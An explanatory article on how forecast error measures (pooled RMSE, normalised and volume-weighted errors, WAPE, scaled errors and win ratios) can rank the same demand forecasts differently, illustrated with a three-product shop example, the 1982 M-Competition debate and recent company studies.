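# Scoring demand forecasts with RMSE, normalised and weighted errors, and win ratios

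## What each score measures, shown on three products

Demand forecasting means estimating how many units of each item customers will want over the coming days, weeks or months. Shops use these estimates to reorder stock, factories to plan production, and spare-parts depots to decide what to keep on the shelf. A large retailer forecasts thousands of items at once and usually has several models to choose from, ranging from a moving average in a spreadsheet to a machine-learning model trained on all the items together. To choose one, its planners have each model forecast a past period and compare the forecasts with what customers bought.

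Klee and Xia (2025), in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, compared models on the daily demand for 3,049 Walmart products over 28 days, which gives 85,372 errors for each run of each model. Planners want to summarise these errors in one number, or at most a few, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is among the most common choices. Demand often differs between products by factors of thousands, so the errors also differ greatly in size. Several defensible ways of combining them can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

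A series is the demand history of one item, such as one product in one shop, and a panel is a set of series that a company forecasts together. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) use "forecast origin" for the last day of demand data available to a model, and "horizon" for the period it has to predict from there. The forecast error is the gap between forecast and demand on one day of the horizon. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, defines it as forecast minus demand, so a forecast of 10 against a demand of 8 gives an error of 2. Others, including Hyndman and Koehler (2006) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, subtract the forecast from demand. The order matters when measuring bias, a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low, but not for RMSE and related measures, because they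 square the error or drop its sign.

In the textbook's example, an average miss of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 and large for one that sells 30. Two models can still be compared on a single product, because both face the same demand and the one that misses by 10 beats the one that misses by 15. Averaging across products is a problem. Misses may run to thousands of units on a fast seller and tens on a slow one, so a plain average of the two depends almost entirely on the fast seller.

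Suppose a shop's daily sales alternate between 900 and 1,100 cartons of milk, 80 and 120 packs of coffee, and 1 and 3 jars of saffron. Any real model would learn this pattern, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Models A and B forecast the same 28 days. For each product, a given model's forecast is off by the same number of units every day, too high on half the days and too low on the other half.

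| Product | Mean daily demand | A's daily miss | B's daily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 1,000 | 100 | 130 |
| Coffee | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Saffron | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

### Scores in units of demand

Write $e_{i,t}$ for the error on product $i$ and day $t$, $H$ for the number of days in the horizon and $N$ for the number of products. The RMSE of one series is the root of the average squared error:

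$$\text{RMSE}_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}e_{i,t}^2}$$

Squaring turns cartons into squared cartons, and the root turns them back, so the RMSE is in units of demand. It reads as the typical size of a miss, with extra weight on the large ones. The mean absolute error (MAE) is also in units of demand and is simply the average miss:

$$\text{MAE}_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}|e_{i,t}|$$

RMSE and MAE are equal when all the misses have the same size, as they do in the shop, and otherwise RMSE is larger. *Error measures* demonstrates this with a flat forecast of 11 against a demand that alternates between 10 and 12. The forecast misses by 1 every month, so over ten months both scores are 1. If a single month's demand jumps from 10 to 20, the MAE rises to 1.8 and the RMSE to 3. RMSE is smallest when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, and MAE is smallest when it is the median.

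To get from one series to a panel, the shortest way is to throw the errors of all products on all days into one heap and take a single RMSE. This is the pooled RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{NH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H}e_{i,t}^2}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{RMSE}_i^2}$$

The second equality holds when every series has the same number of test days. The metrics page of an open-source forecasting library, AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series*, lists the pooled formula simply as RMSE, and Klee and Xia use it too. They add that the result cannot be used to compare data sets with different volumes, because it is still in units of demand.

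Model A's pooled RMSE is the square root of (100² + 30² + 1.6²)/3, which is 60.3 units, and model B's is 75.9. Model A scores better, though neither figure is close to the error on any single product. Milk supplies 10,000 of the 10,903 in A's sum of squares, or 92%, and 16,900 of the 17,301 in B's, or 98%. Even if model B forecast coffee and saffron perfectly, its pooled RMSE would still be 75.1. The pooled MAE does not square the errors, so milk dominates it less, but A still scores better, at 43.9 against 50.3.

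### Scores relative to the size of the product

The normalised RMSE (NRMSE) is the ratio of a series' RMSE to its mean demand $\bar y_i$ over the test days:

$$\text{NRMSE}_i=\frac{\text{RMSE}_i}{\bar y_i}$$

NRMSE has no unit and gives the typical miss as a fraction of mean daily sales. Some people divide by the range of the data (highest value minus lowest) instead of the mean, and *Overlay_dx* (2026), a paper on automating forecast evaluation, uses the name NRMSE for both formulas. A's NRMSE on milk is 0.1 with the mean and 0.5 with the range, so anyone quoting an NRMSE needs to say which one they used.

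With errors normalised by the mean, A scores 0.1 on milk, 0.3 on coffee and 0.8 on saffron, and B scores 0.13, 0.2 and 0.5. The plain average over the three products is 0.400 for A and 0.277 for B. B now wins, and saffron now has the most influence on the score. Saffron makes up 0.2% of the units sold but contributes two thirds of A's total and 60% of B's.

Slow sellers tend to have a high NRMSE because their sales vary more relative to the mean, which has little to do with the models. Blue Yonder, which sells forecasting software, warns that a relative error of 15% in fresh food and 65% in non-perishables need not mean that the fresh-food forecasts are better. If customers buy independently and at random, daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A perfect forecast of the mean then has an NRMSE of 0.03 for a product that sells 1,000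 a day and 0.71 for one that sells 2. (The shop's saffron sells more steadily than that.) An unweighted mean NRMSE over a real assortment therefore depends largely on products for which no forecast could score well.

Planners who find this unreasonable often weight each NRMSE by the product's share of total units:

$$\text{Volume-weighted NRMSE}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\text{NRMSE}_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\bar y_i}{\sum_j \bar y_j}$$

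This score also has no unit and can be read as the typical relative error per unit sold. The shop sells 1,102 units a day, so milk gets a weight of 0.907, coffee 0.091 and saffron 0.002. Model A scores 0.119 and model B 0.137, so A is ahead again.

For absolute errors the usual choice is the weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which many planners know as wMAPE and some papers as normalised deviation, ND:

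$$\text{WAPE}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_t|e_{i,t}|}{\sum_i\sum_t y_{i,t}}$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the demand for product $i$ on day $t$. The WAPE is the error in units per unit sold. Because the misses in the shop are constant, the WAPE equals the volume-weighted NRMSE, 0.119 for A and 0.137 for B. If the misses were uneven, the WAPE would be smaller than the volume-weighted NRMSE.

### Scores relative to a naive forecast

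A naive forecast repeats the last known value. Its errors on a series' own history measure how hard that series is to predict by doing nothing clever, and Hyndman and Koehler proposed dividing by them. The result is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), and the squared version is the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE). With $T$ days of history:

$$\text{MASE}_i=\frac{\text{MAE}_i}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_{i,t}-y_{i,t-1}|},\qquad \text{RMSSE}_i=\frac{\text{RMSE}_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_{i,t}-y_{i,t-1})^2}}$$

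Neither has a unit. A MASE of 2 means the forecast's errors are on average twice as large as the naive forecast's errors on the historical data. AutoGluon uses a seasonal version, in which the naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last season. A MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecast is poor, because the naive errors come from forecasts one step ahead, while the errors being scored often come from forecasts many steps ahead. *Error measures* cites a tourism forecasting competition in which competitive methods had a MASE of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

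If the shop's history has the same zigzag as its test days, the naive forecast missed milk by 200 cartons every day, coffee by 40 packs and saffron by 2 jars. Model A's scaled errors are then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8, and model B's are 0.65, 0.5 and 0.5. Model B wins, with an average of 0.550 against model A's 0.683.

Normalised errors are comparable only if they are all divided by the same benchmark error. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a study of forecasts for an online marketplace, describes a mistake of this kind. The researchers had divided the single models' errors by the seasonal naive forecast's RMSE, but a blend's error by that forecast's MAE, which is smaller. This made the blend's score too high by a constant factor, which was the only reason the rule they were testing looked far worse than doing nothing.

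RMSSE is also ambiguous when it covers a panel of series. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding* (2025) gives a formula that takes a root for each series and then averages the roots. AutoGluon's formula averages the scaled squares over all series and then takes one root, which puts more weight on the badly forecast series. Suppose one model has scaled errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1 on three series, and another has 0.72 on all three. Averaging separate roots gives 0.70 for the first model and 0.72 for the second, so the first scores better. Taking a single root gives 0.755 for the first and 0.72 for the second, so the second scores better.

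### Counting wins

The win ratio leaves the size of errors out altogether. It is the share of series on which one model has the lower error:

$$\text{Win ratio of B over A}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{RMSE}_i^{B}<\text{RMSE}_i^{A}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. B wins on coffee and saffron, so its win ratio is two thirds. Any other per-series error can replace the RMSE, and some people count single days instead of whole series. Forecasting researchers often call this measure Percent Better.

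The win ratio is attractive because a huge error on one product can change it by only one product. If B had missed milk by 1,300 cartons a day instead of 130, its win ratio would still be two thirds. This insensitivity to the size of errors is also why Hyndman and Koehler left such counts out of their comparison. Davydenko and Fildes (2016) note in *Forecast Error Measures* that ties cause another problem. When two models often produce the same forecast, as happens with products that rarely sell, a model can win fewer than half the cases without being any worse.

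| Score | Unit | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RMSE | units | 60.3 | 75.9 | A |
| Pooled MAE | units | 43.9 | 50.3 | A |
| Mean NRMSE | none | 0.400 | 0.277 | B |
| Volume-weighted NRMSE | none | 0.119 | 0.137 | A |
| WAPE | none | 0.119 | 0.137 | A |
| Mean MASE or RMSSE | none | 0.683 | 0.550 | B |
| Win ratio | share of products | 1/3 | 2/3 | B |

### Why volume weights cancel the normalisation

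Model A wins on the volume-weighted NRMSE for a simple reason. Put the definition of the weight next to the definition of NRMSE:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\text{NRMSE}_i=\sum_i\frac{\bar y_i}{\sum_j\bar y_j}\cdot\frac{\text{RMSE}_i}{\bar y_i}=\frac{\sum_i\text{RMSE}_i}{\sum_j\bar y_j}$$

Each product's mean demand cancels, because the weight multiplies by it and the normalisation divides by it. The weighted score is therefore the sum of the per-series RMSEs divided by the shop's total daily volume, which gives 131.6/1,102 for A and 151/1,102 for B. The total volume is the same for both models, so adding up the raw RMSEs without normalising would rank them the same way. Milk accounts for 76% of A's score and 86% of B's.

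The volume-weighted NRMSE adds up the products' RMSEs, while the pooled RMSE adds up their squares, so the pooled score gives more weight to the largest product. If B missed milk by 105 cartons instead of 130, its volume-weighted NRMSE would fall to 0.114, below A's 0.119, but its pooled RMSE would be 61.7, still above A's 60.3. For any miss on milk between about 102.5 and 110.6 cartons, B wins on volume-weighted NRMSE and A wins on pooled RMSE.

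WAPE is likewise a weighted average of percentage errors. A day's absolute percentage error is its miss divided by its demand, so weighting each day in proportion to its demand cancels the demand and leaves the WAPE. For example, model A's miss of 1.6 jars of saffron is 160% on a day that sells 1 and 53% on a day that sells 3. The plain average of the two is 107%. Weighted 1 to 3 by demand, the average is 80%, which is 1.6 divided by the mean demand of 2. Kolassa and Schütz (2007) interpret the ratio this way in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE*. The interpretation requires demand above zero on every day, though WAPE can be calculated as long as at least one day has demand.

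A score can therefore have no unit and still depend on scale. AutoGluon's page groups WAPE with MAE and RMSE, as scores for users who care more about series with large values.

The cancellation is exact only if the weight and the denominator contain the same demand figure. In practice, planners often take the weights from past sales so they can fix them before the test, while the denominators come from the test days. Each product's RMSE is then multiplied by the ratio of its past demand to its demand in the test. This ratio is close to 1 and has little effect for a product with steady sales, but it can decide the result for a product that has grown. If milk had sold 300 cartons a day in the past and 1,000 in the test, its ratio would be 0.3, the scores would be 0.153 for A and 0.149 for B, and B would win with the same forecasts.

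Changing the weights or the denominator changes how much a missed unit of each product counts. *Error measures* mentions weighting by cost or margin instead of units. Weighting by sales value cancels the units and leaves the price, so if coffee and saffron cost four times as much as milk, B wins. With RMSSE, volume weights leave the ratio of mean demand to the naive forecast's error, which is 5 for milk, 2.5 for coffee and 1 for saffron. A missed carton of milk then counts five times as much as a missed jar of saffron.

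### Averages of ratios and ratios of sums

Any ratio of sums is likewise a weighted average of the single ratios, with the denominators as weights. MASE has a ratio-of-sums version, which divides the sum of a model's misses across the shop by the sum of the naive forecast's misses (242 a day). A gets 0.544 and B gets 0.624, so A wins, although B won on the average of the three scaled errors.

In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) compared 38 methods for forecasting spare parts demand. They divided each part's error by the error of a simple reference forecast over the same months. When they averaged these ratios across parts, a weighted moving average led with 0.803, but when they divided the summed errors by the summed reference errors, the pretrained model TimesFM led with 0.831. The researchers say the order depends on the way of averaging. That may not account for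 all of the change, because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of parts. The average includes only the 3,828 parts in the operator's order book, while the pooled ratio covers the whole benchmark.

Software usually makes this choice without documenting it. The documentation of fev, a library for evaluating forecasts, is an exception. When a task has several target columns, fev scores each column and averages the scores, and AutoGluon's *Metrics* notes that for WAPE the result differs from joining all the columns first. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025), a study at a car maker, also states that it averages first over the horizon within each series and then across series.

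The arithmetic mean of error ratios can make a model look worse than the naive forecast even when its gains and losses balance. Davydenko and Fildes give the example of a model that halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another. The gain and the loss are equal and opposite, but the arithmetic mean of 1/2 and 2 is 1.25. They recommend the geometric mean, which here is 1.

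### Dividing by one constant for the whole panel

Some scores normalise the whole panel at once, for example by dividing the pooled RMSE by the mean demand across all series and days. For the shop that mean is 1,102/3, or 367.3 units, so A scores 0.164 and B scores 0.207. B's score is 26% above A's, the same gap as between their pooled RMSEs. The mean demand doesn't depend on the model, so both RMSEs are divided by the same number and their ranking can't change. Hewamalage and colleagues note that scaling a whole data set by any constant leaves the relative sizes of its errors unchanged, and the large series still dominate.

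The division does help when comparing a model's performance on one data set with its performance on another whose volumes are larger. But the names don't make clear which version is meant. *DeepAR* (2017), which introduced the neural forecasting model of that name, labels the panel version RMSE. Hewamalage and colleagues list the same formula as NRMSE, which is also the usual name for the ratio within a single series. On the shop's forecasts, a table headed "NRMSE" could therefore show A ahead, with 0.164 against 0.207, or B ahead, with 0.277 against 0.400.

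## The 1982 M-Competition: a few series decided the squared error

In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, of the business school INSEAD, reported that simple forecasting methods did about as well as statistically sophisticated ones. Many statisticians didn't believe it, and some blamed Makridakis for running the sophisticated methods badly. He then organised a larger test, now called the M-Competition, in which experts ran the methods themselves. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results.

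The M-Competition used 1,001 series. Of these, 302 came from firms and their divisions, 236 from whole industries, 319 from national economies (GNP and its components, for example) and 144 from population statistics. The organisers held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, and the 24 methods forecast them from the earlier data. The simplest method was the naive forecast, and the most laborious was Box-Jenkins, in which an analyst inspects each series and picks a statistical model for it. Box-Jenkins took more than an hour per series on average, so the organisers let the experts running it and two other methods forecast only 111 of the series.

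The results give five measures of accuracy. The mean squared error (MSE) is the square of the RMSE. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages each miss as a percentage of the actual value, and the third measure is the median of those percentages. The other two are each method's average rank and "percentage better", an early win ratio. *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) collected responses from seven outside experts and most of the competitors. Makridakis wrote there that the competition paper gained tables with every revision, because participants objected to interpretations and asked for the tables in which their own method did better.

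The ranking of the methods depended on the error measure. A simple average of six methods' forecasts beat each of the six on MAPE and on average rank, but three of the six consistently beat that average on MSE. All three were forms of exponential smoothing, which weights recent data most heavily. MOFC's *M1 competition*, a summary by the centre behind the later competitions, lists this dependence among the four main conclusions.

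### One average for GNP and unemployment

At each horizon, the MSE averaged one squared error from every series, so its root is a pooled RMSE. The errors kept their original units, so the sum mixed errors in money with errors in numbers of people. Michael Geurts, one of the outside experts, illustrated the problem with GNP and the unemployment rate. Suppose one method misses a GNP of 3,000 billion dollars by 30 billion and an unemployment rate of 8% by 2 points. Its MSE is (900 + 4)/2, or 452. A second method misses GNP by 33 billion and gets unemployment exactly right, so its MSE is 1,089/2, or about 545, and the first method wins. If GNP were recorded in trillions, the same forecasts would give the first method an MSE of 2.0 and the second 0.0005, so the second would win.

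Paul Newbold pointed out that multiplying some of the series by 1,000 would change how the methods' scores compare. Makridakis replied that companies average unlike things all the time, since a firm's sales growth combines tables, chairs and refrigerators. But accountants convert these into money before adding them up. Makridakis also argued that any problem with averaging applied equally to every method. The formula was the same for all, but it favoured whichever method happened to do well on the series with the largest numbers.

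Makridakis and colleagues noted that one method, Automatic AEP, had one of the best MSEs on the 1,001 series and one of the worst on the 111, while its other four scores were more consistent. They also scored Holt-Winters exponential smoothing on nine separate samples from the full set. Its MSE varied more from sample to sample than its MAPE, and its rank and "percentage better" scores varied least.

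### Five series out of 1,001

Bayesian forecasting had the lowest MSE, averaged over all horizons, on both the 1,001 series and the 111, though it was mediocre on the other measures. The method revises its estimates of level, trend and season with each new value and allows for sudden jumps. Everette Gardner, a US Navy supply officer who wrote one of the commentaries, noted that its designers had meant it to avoid large errors, so its lead on MSE could be a real achievement.

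Robert Fildes, who had run the Bayesian method in the competition, recalculated the result using the geometric mean of the squared errors. Multiplying a series by 1,000 raises every method's geometric mean by the same factor, so units cannot affect the ranking. The Bayesian method no longer beat exponential smoothing. This alone doesn't refute Gardner, because a geometric mean also gives much less weight to large misses, which the Bayesian method was supposed to avoid.

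In 1986 Arnold Zellner declared the Bayesian method the most accurate in the competition because it had the lowest RMSE. Chris Chatfield, a statistician at Bath, re-examined the data in *Apples, oranges and mean square error* (1988). As Armstrong and Collopy (1992) report in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, he showed that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE rankings and that the other 996 had little effect. Squaring gives large errors much more weight. If five series had errors 100 times as large as the rest, they would account for a third of the total absolute error but 98% of the total squared error.

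Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, also concluded that good MSE performance in the competition was due solely to a few series and arose from their scale. Their verdict carries some weight because Fildes had run the winning method and Makridakis had defended the averaging. They also answered Newbold's separate complaint that many methods were fitted by minimising squared errors and then judged on absolute errors. They argued that people use the same forecast in too many ways for matching the two to be practical, and that there was little evidence it would change which method did best.

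### Armstrong and Collopy's test of six measures

In a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts, practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other measure for comparing methods, and academics preferred it even more strongly. Armstrong and Collopy tested whether this preference was justified by comparing RMSE, pooled across series as above, with five unitless measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-Competition.

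Two of these were MAPE and its median version, MdAPE. Percent Better was a method's win ratio against the random walk, their name for the naive forecast. The last two used the relative absolute error (RAE), a method's absolute error divided by the random walk's error on the same forecast. If a method forecasts 120, the random walk forecasts 105 and the actual value is 115, the RAE is 5/10, or 0.5. GMRAE is the geometric mean of the RAEs across series, and MdRAE is their median.

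They judged reliability by whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on different samples of series. They split the annual series into five groups of 18 and the quarterly ones into five groups of about 20. They used each measure to rank the methods within each group, with 11 methods for the annual data and 13 for the quarterly data. For each measure, they computed the rank correlation between every pair of groups, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They did this for both a short and a long horizon.

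With RMSE, the correlation between the rankings from different groups of series averaged 0.20 over the four tests. For quarterly forecasts eight quarters ahead it was −0.13, so the ranking from one group was no use for predicting the ranking in another. Percent Better was the most reliable, at 0.70. Armstrong and Collopy calculated that RMSE would need 170 annual series to be as reliable as Percent Better with 18. That figure is doubtful, because their significance formula takes the number of items ranked, here the 11 methods, but they entered the number of series.

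Construct validity, their second criterion, is whether a measure captures accuracy at all. They had no independent yardstick, so they checked whether the measures agreed with each other. On a group of 18 series, the RMSE ranking correlated −0.31 with the MdRAE ranking, and the average correlation over all pairs of measures was 0.34. On all 90 annual series, these rose to 0.79 and 0.68. They took this as a sign that the measures reflect the same thing and that small samples obscure it. They also averaged the six rankings into a consensus and correlated each measure with it. RMSE came last and Percent Better second to last, probably because RMSE gives large errors extra weight and Percent Better doesn't take the size of errors into account.

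Their remaining criteria were protection against outliers, sensitivity to small improvements in a model, and relation to decisions. They rated these by judgement.

| Measure | Reliability (average correlation) | Agreement with consensus | Outlier protection | Sensitivity | Relation to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.62 | poor | good | good |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 0.69 | good | poor | poor |
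| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.90 | poor | good | fair |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 0.89 | good | poor | fair |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 0.89 | fair | good | poor |
| MdRAE | 0.58 | 0.88 | good | poor | poor |

Percent Better and RMSE have nearly opposite strengths. Percent Better doesn't change when a method that already beats the random walk on a series improves further, or when a terrible error shrinks but stays slightly larger than the random walk's. RMSE reflects both improvements in units a manager can use, since the cost of a bad stock forecast depends on the amount of surplus stock or lost sales. The relative measures treat a cut in error from 40 to 20 as equal to a cut from 10 to 5.

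No measure was best on every criterion, so the recommendations depend on the task. Armstrong and Collopy chose GMRAE for tuning a model's parameters, MdRAE for selecting a method when few series are available, and MdAPE for selecting one when many are. They advised against using RMSE to draw general conclusions about which method is more accurate.

These choices are hard to apply to a shop's slow sellers. A percentage error is undefined in a month with zero sales, and the RAE is infinite whenever the random walk is exactly right and the method is not. Armstrong and Collopy replaced RAEs below 0.01 and above 10 with those limits, which affected 2% to 4% of single-horizon forecasts. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler objected to the recommended measures mainly because of these infinite and undefined values, and proposed scaled errors to avoid them.

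### When large misses are the expensive ones

Gardner had already argued for squared error in 1983. A factory's capacity is fixed in the short run, so a large underestimate of demand loses market share before the factory can expand, and a large overestimate can push output below the break-even point. In a fixed budget, one large error does more damage than several small ones. Planners also base safety stocks, the reserves held against forecast errors, on the variability of those errors, which the MSE measures. Makridakis agreed that MSE suited inventories, though it treats overestimates and underestimates equally, and holding too much stock may not cost the same as running out. Gardner accepted that averaging over unlike series made the competition's MSEs hard to interpret, and suggested first grouping series of similar size.

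The journal that published Armstrong and Collopy's study also printed five commentaries and their reply, *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992). Chatfield wrote that comparing models by MSE is "perfectly reasonable" for a single series, but that averaging raw MSEs across a group of series can be disastrous and that readers should disregard the M-Competition's MSE results. Stephen Taylor, who worked in finance, objected to protecting a score from outliers. He argued that sudden jumps in market prices are real and expensive, so a measure that discards them leaves out what matters most. In their study's limitations section, Armstrong and Collopy similarly conceded that RMSE might be right for floods, power shortages and the cash flow of weak companies "if scaling is not a problem".

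Dennis Ahlburg and Fildes both doubted the agreement test, because they thought it wrong to mark a measure down for disagreeing with the others. Fildes argued that when two sound measures disagree, researchers should report the disagreement as a finding about the data. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy went further and called the search for a single best measure hopeless. They wanted forecasters to study the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, using several measures. Armstrong and Collopy answered that their own work had already produced several thousand summary statistics. They said that people with many measures to choose from tend to pick the one that confirms their beliefs, as had happened in the M-Competition, and asked researchers to choose and justify a measure in advance. Ahlburg had found that none of seventeen papers on population forecasts gave a reason for its measure.

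Nobody in this exchange defended a raw RMSE averaged over series in unrelated units. Newbold's multiplication by 1,000 is an arbitrary change of units for GNP, but when a company forecasts its own products, one that sells a thousand times as much as another does take up more of the warehouse. If the company measures all errors in money, or in a unit that costs about the same to misjudge for every product, the big sellers' influence on the RMSE reflects real costs. Measuring errors in cartons and jars doesn't guarantee this, because counting milk in crates of ten would cut its squared errors a hundredfold.

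Even then, a ranking that rests on a few products can easily change. Armstrong and Collopy tested whether rankings carry over to other series, but a shop that forecasts the same products every month needs to know whether rankings carry over to other dates. The M-Competition forecast each series from one date only. David Pack, another of the 1983 commentators, used the same model to forecast a well-known series of airline passenger numbers from seven consecutive months. The MSE over the first year ranged from 83 to 196, and over the second year the largest was 4.9 times the smallest. Two competitors, Robert Carbone and Allan Andersen, repeated part of the competition with many starting dates per series, making 1,528 one-step forecasts with each of two methods. They scored these with MAPE and judged the results similar to the originals. However, the small difference between the methods reversed.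 Box-Jenkins had scored 10.3% and Automatic AEP 9.8% from a single date, but over all the dates Box-Jenkins scored 9.8% and Automatic AEP 10.2%.

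## Small companies and a car maker: dividing the error by the size of the series

The M-Competition's MSE depended on whether a series was recorded in billions or trillions. Dividing each series' error by the size of the series removes this problem, but planners can measure size in several ways. Of two recent company studies, the first divided by the range of sales and the second by a naive forecast's errors on past data.

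### Five small and medium-sized companies

*Automated Demand Forecasting in Small to Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Gärtner, Lippert and Konigorski, December 2024) describes a forecasting pipeline for companies that have no data scientists. The pipeline reads past sales from the company's ERP system (the software that records orders, stock and production), trains several models and recommends one for each product. The funding came from a software company that uses the pipeline commercially.

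Their NRMSE divides a product's RMSE by its highest monthly sales minus its lowest. The printed formula for RMSE omits the division by the number of months. If the software omitted it too, every score on a 12-month test is about 3.5 times too large, but the ranking of the models is unchanged.

To find candidates for the pipeline, the researchers first tried 33 models and variants on 51 products that one company had picked. Each model forecast 18 months, starting in January 2020. A convolutional neural network had the lowest average NRMSE, 0.312. Holt-Winters smoothing averaged 4.896, with a standard deviation of 25.9 across products. For 51 non-negative scores to have that mean and standard deviation, at least one must be above 138, so a single product accounted for more than half of the average. The researchers attribute the high average to a few forecasts that greatly overestimated sales,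 and say Holt-Winters did reasonably well on many products. Averaging its forecasts with those of three other models gave an NRMSE of 1.469, while taking the median of the same four forecasts gave 0.369. They kept Holt-Winters anyway, partly because future users might already rely on it.

The main test used five companies. A, B and C sold food and nutrition products, while D and E sold electronics. D's sales came from projects. The researchers simulated using the pipeline on 1 January 2023. The models forecast 2022 from earlier data, and the pipeline recommended the model with the lowest RMSE for each product. The researchers then retrained the models with 2022 included and used them to forecast 2023.

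The evaluation included only products with sales in 2023, which left 5,947 of 14,013. This filter uses information that nobody had in January 2023. It removes discontinued products, so a model that kept forecasting sales for them was not penalised.

Deep learning had the lowest average NRMSE in companies B, D and E, and ARIMA, the type of statistical model used in the Box-Jenkins method, had the lowest in A and C. Holt-Winters had an average NRMSE of 1.31 in Company C and 10.54 in Company E, but it was most often the best model for individual products in 2023. Deep learning was best on 35% of products in Company D, 27% in A and 24% in B. A company choosing one model for all its products would therefore pick deep learning or ARIMA by average NRMSE, but Holt-Winters by number of wins.

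Gärtner and colleagues also wanted to know how often the recommended model was best. They give the share of products for which the pipeline recommended each model and the share for which each was best, but not how often the two coincided. The two sets of shares differ noticeably. On the 2022 data the pipeline mostly recommended Holt-Winters, followed by a model that adds trend and seasonal terms. In Company E it recommended each for 42% of the products. In 2023 deep learning was best for a larger share of products than the pipeline had recommended it for.

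The benchmark was the mean of previous sales, which the companies commonly used for planning, rather than a repeat of the last value. For each product the researchers divided the model's NRMSE by the benchmark's. Both errors are divided by the same range, which cancels, so any other shared denominator would have given the same ratio. The recommended models beat the benchmark by a statistically significant margin in companies A, C, D and E, but not in B (p = 0.42), although B had 1,234 products. The paper's abstract instead says that D, the project-based company, saw no benefit. In every company some recommended models did worse than the benchmark.

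The models that turned out best in 2023 still failed to beat the benchmark on some products, particularly in companies A, B and C. In Company C, the benchmark was the best forecast for 21% of the products. The "best" models beat the benchmark in all five companies, with p-values as low as 10⁻²¹¹, but this is weak evidence because the lowest of several errors, picked after seeing the demand, will nearly always be lower than the error of a single forecast chosen in advance.

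### A car maker's 4,386 series

*Automobile demand forecasting* (November 2025) forecasts monthly orders for a German premium car brand. Its 4,386 series, each for one type of car in one market, are summed into four higher levels, the highest being the whole brand. The models forecast six months ahead from each of seven dates. The paper uses RMSSE as the main score within each level and WAPE, which it calls WMAPE, to compare levels.

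They left out revenue weights because these can distort results and because production planning needs precision in units. They didn't use volume weights either. They calculated RMSSE and WAPE for each series and took a plain average, so a type with a few orders a month counts as much as a best seller. Their WAPE gives more weight to busy months within a series, but not to larger series in the average. A factory that cares about total units would want volume weights, but equal weights are easier to defend for a company that has to plan parts for hundreds of rare variants.

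These are some of the results for single car types. Bias here is demand minus forecast, as a share of demand, so a positive value means the forecasts were too low.

| Model | RMSSE | WAPE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree models trained on groups of series chosen by an optimiser | 0.418 | 0.695 | 0.500 |
| The same, with groups taken from the product hierarchy | 0.469 | 0.654 | 0.348 |
| Average of three tree-based strategies | 0.516 | 0.654 | 0.026 |
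| ARIMA | 0.539 | 1.000 | −0.311 |
| Naive forecast | 0.547 | 1.265 | −0.241 |

The model with the best RMSSE has a bias of 0.5. Forecasts can't be negative, so the bias of one series can't exceed 1, and an average of 0.5 means the forecasts were too low for at least half of the series. The paper calls this bias stable over time, as it would be for a forecast that is always too low. The average of three strategies had almost no bias and a better WAPE, and a factory that used the averaged forecasts to decide how many cars to build would run short less often.

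The level that looks hardest to forecast also depends on the metric. The naive forecast's WAPE rises from 0.156 for the whole brand to 1.265 for single car types, but its RMSSE falls from 0.640 to 0.547. Orders for a single type vary so much from month to month that the RMSSE denominator is large relative to the orders. This is why the researchers used WAPE to compare levels.

They also tested a method for turning the forecasts into whole numbers of cars that add up across the levels. The version tuned for single car types cut the WAPE of exponential smoothing forecasts from 0.600 to 0.529 but raised their RMSSE from 0.605 to 0.823. For ARIMA forecasts, WAPE fell from 0.616 to 0.545 and RMSSE rose from 0.609 to 0.765. WAPE uses absolute errors and RMSSE squared ones, and their denominators also differ, so these figures don't show which difference caused the two measures to move in opposite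 directions.

### One miss, five denominators

*Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) isolates the effect of the denominator. It examines whether managers at a European manufacturer improved the statistical forecasts for 412 household and personal care products by adjusting them, as they had done in 69% of 6,882 cases. When the absolute errors were divided by the naive forecast's error, the average fell from 0.96 before adjustment to 0.90 after it. When the same errors were divided by mean demand, the average rose from 0.36 to 0.37. With the most extreme 5% of values trimmed, the second average also fell, from 0.33 to 0.31, so the apparent harm from the adjustments came from a few products with extreme ratios.

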